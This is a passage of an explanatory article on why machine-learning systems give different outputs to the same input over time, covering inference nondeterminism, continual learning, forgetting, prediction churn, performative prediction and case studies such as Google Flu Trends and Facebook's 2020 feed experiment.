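# Machine-learning systems that give different outputs to the same input over time

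## What it means for the same input to get a different output

A machine-learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs fit a body of data. The weights determine how the program responds to an input. Like ordinary software, a machine-learning system can change when a programmer edits it, but it can also change because somebody trained it again, because it goes on training while people use it, or because it has stored notes from earlier use. After any of these changes, a person who repeats an old question may get a different answer, and what they concluded from the old answer may no longer hold.

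Suppose someone types "Tell me about Richard Feynman" into a chat assistant on 1 March and reads that the physicist was born in Queens, New York. On 1 April the same person types the same prompt and reads that he was born in New York City. Both answers are correct, since Queens is a borough of the city. The dates are invented, but the answers are real outputs of one model, produced with no change to its weights. We can therefore infer very little from such a pair about whether the system changed. To define what counts as a change, it helps to separate the factors that produce an output.

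### What goes into an output

Write the output as

*y* = *f*(*x*, *c*, *w*, *e*)

where *x* is the visible input, *c* the hidden context, *w* the weights, *e* random noise, and *f* the code that runs the model and turns its numbers into text.

By assumption, the visible input stays the same. This input includes earlier messages in a conversation, so a question asked at the start of a chat and the same question asked twenty messages in are different inputs.

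The hidden context is everything the model receives that the user did not type. It usually begins with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the provider or an app developer places before the user's words. It may also include notes from past chats. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article, explains that Anthropic's assistant Claude appears to remember people because the product keeps chat information in a separate database, which the model can consult much like an attached file. Retrieved pages are the other large part of the hidden context. When an assistant searches the web, software fetches documents and adds them to the input alongside the question, so an edit to a page can change the answer even though the model's weights stay the same.

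The weights change when a provider installs a new checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment. The new checkpoint may come from a full training run or from fine-tuning, further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The size of an edit doesn't reliably predict the size of its effect. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an MIT experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, edited 0.016% of a small model's weights, and that model's score on a 500-problem maths test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Training on one subject can also change answers on another, because both depend on the same weights.

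Noise comes mainly from sampling. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

The remaining possibility is that *f* itself has changed. An engineer who adds a filter to the code or raises the temperature makes a written change, which someone can trace to a specific line. New training makes a learned change, in which people choose the data and the goal, and the training procedure produces the new behaviour.

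### The definition

Let *P*ₜ(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the system gives output *y* to input *x* at date *t*, averaged over the noise and over the hidden contexts that occur on that date. Together, these probabilities are the system's input-output relation. A system is **non-stationary** if this relation depends on the date, meaning that *P*ₛ(*y* | *x*) differs from *P*ₜ(*y* | *x*) for at least one input *x*, one output *y* and one pair of dates *s* and *t*. Otherwise it is stationary.

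In the Feynman case, suppose the assistant names Queens in 99% of its answers on both 1 March and 1 April. It is then stationary on this question, although a few users may see two different birthplaces. If the share naming Queens instead falls to 40% by 1 April, the system is non-stationary, but many users would still read "Queens" on both dates and notice no change. Distinguishing these cases requires estimating the frequencies, which takes many requests on each date.

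The definition leaves open where the system ends. An assistant with fixed weights and web search is non-stationary if only the typed question counts as input, because the web changes. If the retrieved pages also count as input, the assistant may be stationary, since the same question with the same pages would produce the same answers with the same probabilities. Both descriptions are correct. An engineer looking for the cause of a changed answer will want the wider definition of input, but a user, who never sees the system prompt and often doesn't see the pages, can only use the narrower one.

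### What non-stationarity is not

Sampling randomness at a fixed date is the easiest thing to confuse with change over time. If a user sends one question a hundred times in an hour, the answers will vary because each is a sample from the same output distribution, *P*ₜ. That variation doesn't show what *P* will be next month.

Concept drift is a change in the world that alters the correct output for an input, whether or not the model changes. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) defines it formally for classification, the task of assigning each case to a class. The paper treats the world as a data source, made up of the probability of each class and the distribution of cases within each class, and says drift has occurred if the source differs between two times. This definition is somewhat broader than a change in correct answers, since the mix of cases can shift while the right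 class for each case stays the same. If an election replaces the prime minister, a model with fixed weights keeps naming the previous one, which is drift without any change in the model. A retrained model may also start describing Feynman's birthplace differently, which is a change in output without drift, since the place he was born is fixed.

Žliobaitė does not count random noise as drift, because the source generating the data is still the same. The definition above applies the same reasoning to a system's outputs. She also notes that in gradual drift, where a new source slowly replaces an old one, the first few cases from the new source are easy to mistake for noise. Similarly, when a system's answers shift gradually, the first odd answers look like random variation.

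The same input can also get different outputs for different people. Two colleagues who type the same question at the same minute can get different answers because one has a year of stored chats on the account and the other signed up that morning. The weights and the date are the same, and only *c*, which includes the stored chats, differs. Reports that a model "has changed" may rest on comparing one person's answer in spring with another's in autumn, which can't separate the effect of the date from that of the account.

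### Why zero randomness still leaves noise

Identical requests to an unchanged model often give different text even when the temperature is set to zero, which makes the software always choose the most likely token. Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. "Inference" means running a model after it has been trained.

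The root cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because rounding removed the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. Thinking Machines summed one set of eight numbers in thousands of random orders and got 102 different totals.

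Rounding alone does not explain why the order of addition varies from one request to the next. Thinking Machines found that the variation mostly does not come from graphics processors (GPUs) finishing parallel calculations in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation. The same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on a GPU, gave exactly the same result every time.

Other users' traffic causes the same input to get different outputs. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes, which changes the rounding. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the number of other people using the service can alter one user's calculation, although nothing from their requests leaks into it. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when two candidate tokens have almost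 equal scores, it can swap their order, and the model then continues with a different text.

To measure this, Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Thinking Machines then replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical.

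At those frequencies, two requests would disagree about the birthplace about 16 times in 1,000. Two whole completions picked at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time, since the most common completion made up 7.8% of the total. Anyone who compared one answer saved in March with one from April would therefore find different text more than nine times in ten, even if the model had not changed. This is why it is useful to run a null test, which compares a system with itself, before comparing outputs across dates.

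This kind of noise can be stationary. If a server receives the same pattern of traffic in April as in March, the distribution of batch sizes stays the same, and so does the distribution of answers. But services gain users, and providers replace their machines. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can significantly alter a model's responses. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the chain and affect accuracy. Moving a model to new hardware may therefore make it non-stationary in the strict sense, even without further training.

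Removing the noise is possible but slows the system down. In a speed test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines needed 26 seconds for 1,000 requests with the standard software, 55 with its first deterministic version and 42 after improving it. The developers of SGLang, another program for running language models, built on this work, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports two independent training runs that produced identical curves. So noise at temperature zero is an engineering choice, and a provider that cares more about speed will probably keep it.

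### From locked models to continuous learning

A **locked model** keeps its weights fixed after release until someone replaces it. Between replacements, its answers to the same input can change only because of context, code or noise. A replacement can abruptly change the input-output relation. Providers may replace a model once a year or several times a day. If the intervals become short enough, replacement amounts to continuous learning, in which new data changes the weights almost as soon as it arrives.

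An **adaptive system** changes its weights or its stored memory in response to data it receives in use. A chat product built on a model with fixed weights can therefore be adaptive if its stored memory changes. A system can also update only some of its weights. Titans, a Google design that Transformer describes, keeps its core model fixed while a small memory module alongside it updates its own weights in real time whenever the input is surprising.

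Adaptive systems also differ in what sets off an update. Žliobaitė separates trigger-based learners, which rebuild their model when a detector signals that the data have changed, from evolving learners, which keep adjusting without such a signal. A changed answer is easier to explain in a trigger-based learner, because there is a trigger date to look up, whereas an evolving learner's old behaviour may not have ended at any particular moment.

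### Where deployed language models stood in late 2026

Transformer reported in January 2026 that a frontier model's weights stay fixed once a developer deploys it, so telling the model in a chat that it did well does not change them. This was for safety as well as technical reasons, since hostile users could otherwise train a model to be racist through their reactions to its answers. But Sholto Douglas, a prominent Anthropic researcher, had predicted that continual learning, the ability to keep adding knowledge without losing the old, would be solved satisfactorily during 2026, so the January report could easily be out of date.

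In November 2025, *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) presented Google's design for learning new tasks without sacrificing old ones. In June 2026, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) still described existing models as unable to learn continually, and proposed a remedy. Google publicised it in a post on 27 October, and Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains the mechanism. While "awake", the model holds new information in fast, temporary components. To "sleep", it stops taking input, transfers that information into fresh long-term weights, and clears the temporary components. It then generates its own practice data, filters them, and trains on what remains. A system like this would change only during sleep. Search Engine Journal infers that the self-generated practice could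 change an answer even when no new information about the subject had come in.

These were experiments on open models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters (roughly, weights), not a product. The new facts came from documents rather than users' chats, and Google gave no plan for deployment. Search Engine Journal still described Google's models as having knowledge frozen at a cutoff date, and allowed about 18 months for evidence that this was changing.

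The Rio Times reports on a preprint of 16 November 2026 in which researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities had a 27-billion-weight model edit its own weights. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session started from the original weights, so no changes accumulated from one session to the next. The newspaper found no independent replication.

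Smaller commercial systems had gone further, with deployed language models whose weights change because of use. Inc. Russia describes Trajectory, an 18-person startup whose platform connects an open model to a customer's working applications, collects data on how well the model does, and retrains it automatically, though the founders insist that people keep control of the training. Its customers include the legal AI company Harvey.

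The January account probably still held for the leading general-purpose models at the end of November 2026, but the evidence is indirect. For example, Elon Musk promised in February that xAI's Grok 4.2 would improve every week. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, a vendor's blog post, took the promise as a sign of continuous learning or rapid fine-tuning. But engineers could also keep the promise by installing a new locked checkpoint every week, and a user would have a hard time telling from outside which was happening.

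## How learning from new data changes answers to old inputs

A model uses the same weights for every input, so a training step that corrects one answer also alters others, including some that nobody wanted to change. This can happen even in a model with only two weights.

### One correction, worked through

Suppose a lender describes each loan applicant by two numbers. A linear scorer multiplies each number by its weight, 0.6 for the first and −0.2 for the second, and adds the results. The lender approves anyone who scores above zero. Applicant A, described by (1, 2), scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.2 and gets the loan.

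Applicant B, described by (2, 1), scores 1.0 and also gets a loan, but then defaults. The lender decides that B should have scored −1 and runs one training step on that example. The step reduces the loss, a measure of how wrong the score is, which here is half the squared difference between the score and the target. B's error is the score minus the target, 1.0 − (−1) = 2. Multiplying the error by B's two numbers gives (4, 2), and multiplying that by a step size of 0.1 gives (0.4, 0.2). Training subtracts this from the weights, which become (0.2, −0.4).

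B now scores 0, so the lender would turn B down. A now scores 0.2 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.6, so the lender would turn A down too, although A's details have not changed and A was not used in the training. A third applicant, C, described by (1, −2), scores 1.0 both before and after the step.

The general formula is

change in A's score = −(step size) × (B's error) × (A · B)

where A · B, the dot product, multiplies the matching numbers of the two applicants and adds the results. For A and B it is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, so A's score changes by −0.1 × 2 × 4 = −0.8. For C and B it is 2 − 2 = 0, so C's score stays where it was. An applicant whose product with B was negative would have gained from B's default. The product of B with itself is 5, so B's own score fell by 1.0, and A fell 80% as far as the applicant whose score the lender meant to correct.

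### From two weights to billions

In the linear scorer, A's two numbers are also the sensitivities of A's score, meaning how much the score changes when each weight increases by one unit. For each input, a neural network also has one sensitivity per weight, but these sensitivities depend on the current values of the weights. The dot product of two inputs' sensitivities replaces A · B. Researchers call the collection of these products the empirical neural tangent kernel.

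Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used this idea to study how training a language model on one example changes its predictions on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the formula for a single step. It has the same three factors as the lender's formula, plus one that accounts for a model's token probabilities having to add up to one. It also has an error term that grows with the square of the step size, so the approximation works best for small steps. The formula applies directly only to the first token of an answer, because each later token depends on the ones before it.

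The kernel can change over many training steps. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) explains that it stays nearly fixed in sufficiently wide networks with suitable starting weights and small step sizes. Fine-tuning a language model doesn't strictly meet those conditions, but *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) compared the kernel during fine-tuning with the kernel at the start and found a similarity above 0.99, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The influences changed in size, but the pattern of which inputs affect which others hardly changed. In principle, a developer could therefore estimate before fine-tuning which old answers are most likely to change. The pattern may not match human ideas of which inputs are related, so side effects like those of harmful fine-tuning are possible.

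### Forgetting and the order of training

If the lender keeps training on applicants like B, the loss does not penalize the drop in A's score, because it depends only on the examples in use. Over thousands of steps, this training can cause catastrophic forgetting, which *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) defines as a model losing previously learned information when it takes in new data.

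A model can forget an old example even when one set of weights would fit both the old and the new. Suppose A repaid the loan, so that A's target is +1. The weights (−1, 1) give A a score of 1 and B a score of −1, and training that kept alternating between the two applicants would approach those weights. If the lender instead trains on each example only once, the result depends on the order, even with the same step size. A scores 0.2 and is approved if the model trains on B first, but scores about −0.33 and is declined if it trains on A first.

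Language models show both effects. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (June 2026), Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros trained three models, each with about a billion weights or fewer, on three tasks in turn to simulate a model on someone's laptop adapting to its owner over time. The tasks were classifying central bank statements by their stance on interest rates, answering school science questions, and solving arithmetic problems, with 500 training examples for each. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Each model kept the same adapter from task to task and never saw examples from earlier tasks again.

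After each task, Paula and colleagues saved a checkpoint and tested it on all three tasks. They also ran it on a fixed reference set of prompts kept out of training, and used KL divergence to compare its next-token probabilities with the original model's. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three tasks and three runs. The starting values are calculated from the gains the researchers report.

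| Model | Before training | After bank statements | After science | After arithmetic | End of training, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.4% | 52.2% | 43.8% | 32.0% | 40.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38.0% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.5% | 53.7% | 57.8% | 48.5% | 50.3% |

Gemma is the clearest example of forgetting. Its accuracy on bank statements rose from 22% to 55% after it learned the first task, then fell to about 31% after it learned from 500 science questions. On average, Qwen lost no accuracy on its earlier tasks. Task order also mattered, and Gemma finished almost nine points higher when it learned arithmetic first and bank statements last.

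At least part of the drop in the last stage has a different cause. Training on arithmetic made all three models worse at arithmetic, by between 11 and 21 points, and forgetting an earlier task can't explain that. The training answers contained only the final number, so the models may have stopped writing out the steps that had helped them, though the experiment did not test this.

Divergence on the reference set also jumped at that stage, from 3.7 to 8.0 for Gemma, 0.4 to 3.3 for Qwen and 0.7 to 3.8 for Llama. Across the 18 trained checkpoints from both orders, higher divergence went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.68). But the correlation was −0.85 in the original order and only −0.29 in the reversed one, where it could easily be due to chance. Divergence can also be low when a model has changed a lot. Llama's was just 0.5 after the first task, although its accuracy on bank statements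 had more than doubled. Paula and colleagues don't report the number or topics of the prompts in the reference set, so it is hard to tell what other changes might not show up in this measure.

### Retraining that leaves average accuracy almost unchanged

Retraining can change individual answers even when the average score barely moves. Prediction churn measures these changes. *Launch and Iterate*, by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, introduced the idea in 2016 and defined churn as the expected percentage of test cases that two classifiers put in different classes.

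Accuracy is a poor guide to churn. Suppose the old classifier is right 90% of the time and the new one 91%. If the new one keeps every correct answer and fixes a few mistakes, churn is 1%. If the two make their mistakes on entirely different cases, churn is 19%, the sum of the two error rates. Cormier and colleagues point out that higher churn makes improvement harder to prove. To be confident that the new classifier is better, a developer needs to check only about 10 disagreements when churn is 1%, but almost 1,000 when it is 19%.

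Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured churn on nine chemistry datasets. They trained small neural networks to classify molecules, for example by biological activity. For each dataset, they made ten new training sets by sampling the original at random, with repeats allowed, and trained a network on each. Depending on the dataset, two networks trained this way differed in accuracy by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but gave different labels to 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules. On the BACE dataset, accuracy differed by 1.8 points, while 16.1% of the labels changed. A laboratory using these predictions to choose which molecules to synthesise would have chosen quite differently after retraining.

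Two of these random training sets share only about 40% of the original examples. A routine update, which adds a little new data to a large old set, would probably cause less churn. The datasets were also small, with between 304 and 4,658 training molecules.

Commercial updates to language models change the training method as well as the data. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In five updates within a model family, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, but the new versions got some questions wrong that the old ones had got right. Researchers call these changes negative flips. When asked to name the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Of 500 short programming tasks,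 the older versions solved between 121 and 296, and their successors failed between 17 and 40 of those. Sheng and Lu took one answer per question from each version at temperature zero. Rounding noise can still change answers at that setting, so training may not have caused some of these flips.

Applicant A's answer was easy to flip because a score of 0.2 is close to the cutoff. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that two classifiers become less likely to disagree on an input as their confidence in their predictions rises. Sheng and Lu found the same tendency on multiple-choice questions. When they picked at random one answer that flipped and one that didn't, the old model had been less confident in the flipped one 65% to 84% of the time, depending on the test and the update. For one set of programming tasks, the figure was 44% to 64%, not far from the 50%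 expected by chance. A model's average confidence over a whole program may not reveal a mistake in a single line. A confident old answer is therefore some evidence that the next version will agree, but weaker evidence when the answer is long.

### When outputs shape the next training data

In many deployed systems, the new data depend partly on what the model did before, as when a company retrains an assistant on users' reactions to its answers. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative.

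Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the standard interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises actual risk by half a point because the bank charges more interest. The first model predicts 10%, the bank sets its rates accordingly, and 15% default. After retraining on that result, the model predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. The next two predictions are 17.5% and 18.75%, and later ones approach 20%. A prediction of 20% leads to a 20% default rate, so further retraining changes nothing.

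Perdomo and colleagues call a model at such a point performatively stable. Let θ stand for the model's weights, ℓ for the loss, and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on that model's predictions. A stable point θₛ satisfies

θₛ = arg min over θ of the average of ℓ(*Z*; θ), with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₛ)

The formula means that θₛ fits the data it helps to produce better than any other weights would.

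Retraining is guaranteed to approach a unique stable point if all three quantities in the inequality ε < γ/β exist and the inequality holds. Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the weights move by one unit, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the weights or the data change. The minimum curvature of the loss, γ, must be positive, so that the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the invented bank example, with half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each round.

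Retraining may never settle when a model's predictions influence the behaviour it is trained to predict. A toy case from Perdomo and colleagues can be illustrated with a navigation app. When the app predicts a jam, drivers stay away and the road is clear. The retrained model predicts a clear road, so drivers return and cause a jam. The prediction alternates forever, even though drivers follow the same rule throughout.

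A stable model also isn't necessarily a good one. If the invented bank predicted 0% instead of 20%, only 10% of borrowers would default, and the bank's average squared error would fall from 0.16 to 0.10. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that stable models can be arbitrarily worse than the best available model.

The theorem covers a narrow range of systems. It assumes that deploying the same model at two different dates would produce the same data, which rules out any outside change. The losses used to train neural networks also generally lack the required bowl shape. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, cites later work in which neural networks did reach stable points, and describes a variant that adds a penalty to slow the retraining and prevent large jumps. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami,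 2024) proves that reusing data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems.

### What it costs to keep old answers

The simplest way to protect old answers is to learn less from new data. In the loan example, A's score falls by 0.8 for every 1.0 that B's falls. If the lender shrinks the training step enough to keep A's score above zero, B's score stays above 0.75, so the lender would still approve B, the mistake the training was meant to correct. Researchers call this conflict between keeping old answers (stability) and learning new ones (plasticity) the stability–plasticity trade-off.

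A more selective method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Cabrera Martin and colleagues count it among the seminal works on forgetting. For applicant A the second weight matters more, because A's second number is twice the first. If the lender freezes that weight entirely, A's score falls by only 0.5 for every 1.0 that B's falls, but A still loses the loan once B's score drops below 0.6. The weights that suit both applicants, (−1, 1), would require the second weight to move from −0.2 to 1, which the penalty discourages.

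Replay, which mixes stored old examples into the new training data, can reach those weights. It takes storage and computing time, and if the correct answers have changed since the developer stored the examples, the model learns outdated ones. Replay also protects only the answers to the stored examples. For example, the weights (−1, 1) give applicant C a score of −3, although training on B alone had left C's score at 1.0.

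Developers can instead give each task its own module. Paula and colleagues mention O-LoRA, which trains a new adapter for every task. If the old adapters stay fixed and the system picks the right one for each input, the old answers stay the same. But the number of adapters grows with the number of tasks, and a fixed adapter can't benefit from later training. Qwen's accuracy on its two earlier tasks rose by about 3 points on average as it learned the later ones, and fixed adapters would have prevented that gain.

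Another approach, called distillation, trains the new model partly to reproduce the old model's predictions. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, show that this is equivalent to training under an explicit limit on churn. Cormier and colleagues had earlier tried a similar method on three datasets with three kinds of classifier. It reduced churn in all nine combinations, generally by about 20% and once by 46%, with little change in accuracy. Stronger settings reduced churn further but made the new model less responsive to good changes. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) identifies the same weakness in distillation, and *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that protecting the classes a model already knows can leave it poorly trained on new ones.

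Some churn comes from the random choice of training examples, and removing it need not reduce what a model learns. Prastalo and Jablonka averaged the predictions of five networks, each trained on a different random draw of the data. This reduced churn by 40% to 54% on every dataset with no loss of accuracy, but used five times as much computing as a single network. They also trained pairs of networks on different draws with a penalty for disagreeing, which reduced label flips on the BACE dataset from 16.1% to 5.7% and used twice as much computing as a single network.

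A developer can also keep the old model running and send it the questions that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of the questions in three combinations of update and test. In each one, the old model corrected some of the flipped answers but also missed some questions that the new model would have answered correctly. Only one combination showed a clear net gain, of about three problems on a 164-problem programming test (1.8 percentage points).

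## Search and feed ranking: changes written by engineers and changes learned from clicks

A ranking system determines which web pages, posts or videos a person sees, and in what order. Engineers edit these systems, and training fits their weights to records of what people clicked or watched.

Suppose a search engine scores each page by adding two numbers, which are how well the text matches the query and *w* times how recent the page is. Page P has a match of 0.8 and a recency of 0.2, and page Q has 0.7 and 0.9. If *w* is 0.1, P ranks first, with 0.82 to Q's 0.79. If an engineer who wants fresher results raises *w* to 0.3, Q ranks first, with 0.97 to P's 0.86. Anyone who reads this written change can work out its effect. Q overtakes P when *w* exceeds about 0.14, and the same arithmetic gives the crossing point for any other pair of pages.

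Automatic training could also raise *w* from 0.1 to 0.3, without anyone editing it, because users have been clicking on recent pages. The search results would be exactly the same as after the engineer's edit, but nobody would have chosen 0.3, which would result from thousands of clicks. With a single adjustable number, an engineer can still look at the new value and see what it does, but nobody can do that with the weights of a large neural network.

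### How a search company launches a change

Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* describes how the company decides whether to launch a change. Search quality raters from outside the company compare results with and without the proposed change and explain which they prefer. Google also runs live experiments, turning the change on for a small share of users, usually 0.1% at first, and comparing them with a control group. Analysts look at what people click, how long they take to click, how many searches they make and how many they abandon. Experienced engineers and data scientists then review the results and approve or reject the launch.

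In 2023 Google ran 719,326 search quality tests, 124,942 side-by-side experiments and 16,871 live experiments, and launched 4,781 changes, or about 13 a day. In 2018 it launched 3,234, about 9 a day. In July 2026 Google still gave the 2023 count as its latest. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google*, a trade article on the 2018 figures, points out that launches include changes to layout as well as ranking, in unknown proportions.

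The count of launches also leaves out changes still being tested. Search Engine Journal notes that Google runs many tests at once, and Search Engine Land's *Inside Google's secret search systems* describes a leaked list of nearly 1,200 experiments, more than 800 of them active in June 2025. The anthropologist Nick Seaver has pointed out that outsiders have no single algorithm to study when many test versions run at once. If each of 800 experiments independently included a random 0.1% of users, about 55% of users would be in at least one. The real shares may be quite different, but two people who compare their search results on the same afternoon may well be using different versions of the code.

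### Google Flu Trends

Changes written by engineers can invalidate conclusions drawn from past behaviour even when no model learns anything. Google Flu Trends used the volume of certain searches to estimate how many visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the same quantity, typically two weeks late. Google's engineers built the tool by selecting, from 50 million search terms, those that best matched 1,152 CDC data points. They updated it in 2009, after it missed that year's swine flu pandemic.

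In February 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that Google Flu Trends was predicting more than double the CDC's figure. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) showed that the overestimates had started much earlier. The tool overshot by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013. A simple projection from three-week-old CDC data was more accurate.

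Google's method of choosing search terms was part of the problem. It had 50 million candidates and so few data points that some terms were bound to match the flu record by coincidence. Searches about high school basketball, for example, rise in winter, as flu does, and the developers had to remove them by hand. According to Lazer and colleagues, the first version was partly detecting winter rather than flu.

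They also blame changes in the search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it had begun to show possible diagnoses to people who typed symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". If someone searches for "flu" and Google suggests a search for flu treatments, a click on the suggestion adds another flu-related search even though no one else has fallen ill. Google's search blog listed 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone.

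The evidence for this second explanation is indirect. Google never published the tool's 45 search terms, so nobody outside the company could rerun it. Lazer and colleagues used Google Correlate, a public tool for finding searches that follow a given pattern over time. They found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the flu tool's errors. The usual explanation at the time, that alarming news coverage had made healthy people search for flu, can't easily explain two years of overestimates. The tool also hadn't made errors like these during earlier scares.

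The flu model kept its 2009 form for the whole period, so the same search counts would have produced the same estimate. The number of searches that went with a given amount of flu had changed, which is concept drift, and Google's engineers were probably part of the reason. Regular correction would have removed much of the resulting error, because one week's error was a good predictor of the next week's. When Lazer and colleagues combined the tool's estimates with recent CDC data and the tool's recent errors, the average error fell by about half.

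### The dispute over Facebook's feed in 2020

A randomised experiment can go wrong in a similar way if one of the things it compares changes halfway through. In a study published in *Science* in 2023, Guess and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of Facebook users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The control group kept Facebook's usual ranking algorithm. According to *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), people with the chronological feed spent less time on the site, but their political attitudes did not change substantially. Guess and colleagues also found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which made the algorithm appear to protect users against misinformation.

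Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Facebook's owner, Meta, had changed the algorithm during the experiment. Around the November 2020 presidential election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures designed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues counted views of news articles from more than a thousand outlets and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of views was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than in the rest of the year they studied.

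Without the measures, the usual algorithm might have shown about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, rather than 40.9% less. This rough estimate assumes that the measures cut the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% during the period of lower views, which covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and had no effect on the other 40 days. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the algorithmic feed averaged 59.1 and would have averaged about 68 without the measures.

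The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, so this comparison is only an illustration. Guess and colleagues counted a post as untrustworthy if it came from a user with two or more reports, whereas Bagchi and colleagues relied on ratings of news outlets. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation could have affected their estimate. A much better comparison would be hard to make because the exact timing of most of the 63 measures isn't public.

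Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their original paper that the results might have been different with another ranking system. That caveat is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a comparison with Facebook's feed as it was during those three months. Random assignment still supports that comparison, because both groups lived through the same election at the same time. It gives much weaker support to a general claim about what Facebook's algorithm does in an ordinary year, which is the claim Bagchi and colleagues think many readers took away. They add that other results of the experiment might also fail to replicate if those results depend on how much misinformation people saw.

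Guess and colleagues had registered their design in advance so that they couldn't adjust it to suit the results, but Meta had no such obligation for its algorithm. Researchers can't easily avoid this problem by running their own experiments, because these generally need the platform's help. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, notes that platforms rarely give it.

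### From a click to new weights

Meta could in principle have given the researchers a list of its 63 measures, but a useful list is harder to imagine for a system that trains all day. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe such a system in *Monolith*. It comes from ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. They name BytePlus Recommend, a recommendation service for other businesses, as a product that uses it. They argue that a recommender has to learn quickly because a person's interests can shift from minute to minute.

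A Monolith model learns from clicks by changing two sets of weights. The larger set consists of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent individual users, videos and other items. The smaller set, the dense weights, belongs to a neural network that every request passes through.

1. A user clicks on an item, and the software records the action in a queue. A second queue receives the features, the facts about the user and the item that go into a prediction.
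2. A program called the joiner pairs the action with the right features, using a key unique to each request. Some actions come late, for example when a person buys something days after seeing it, so the joiner keeps features that are still waiting for an action on disk.
3. The pair becomes a training example. People ignore far more items than they click, so the system trains on only a sample of the ignored ones and later corrects its predictions for the imbalance.
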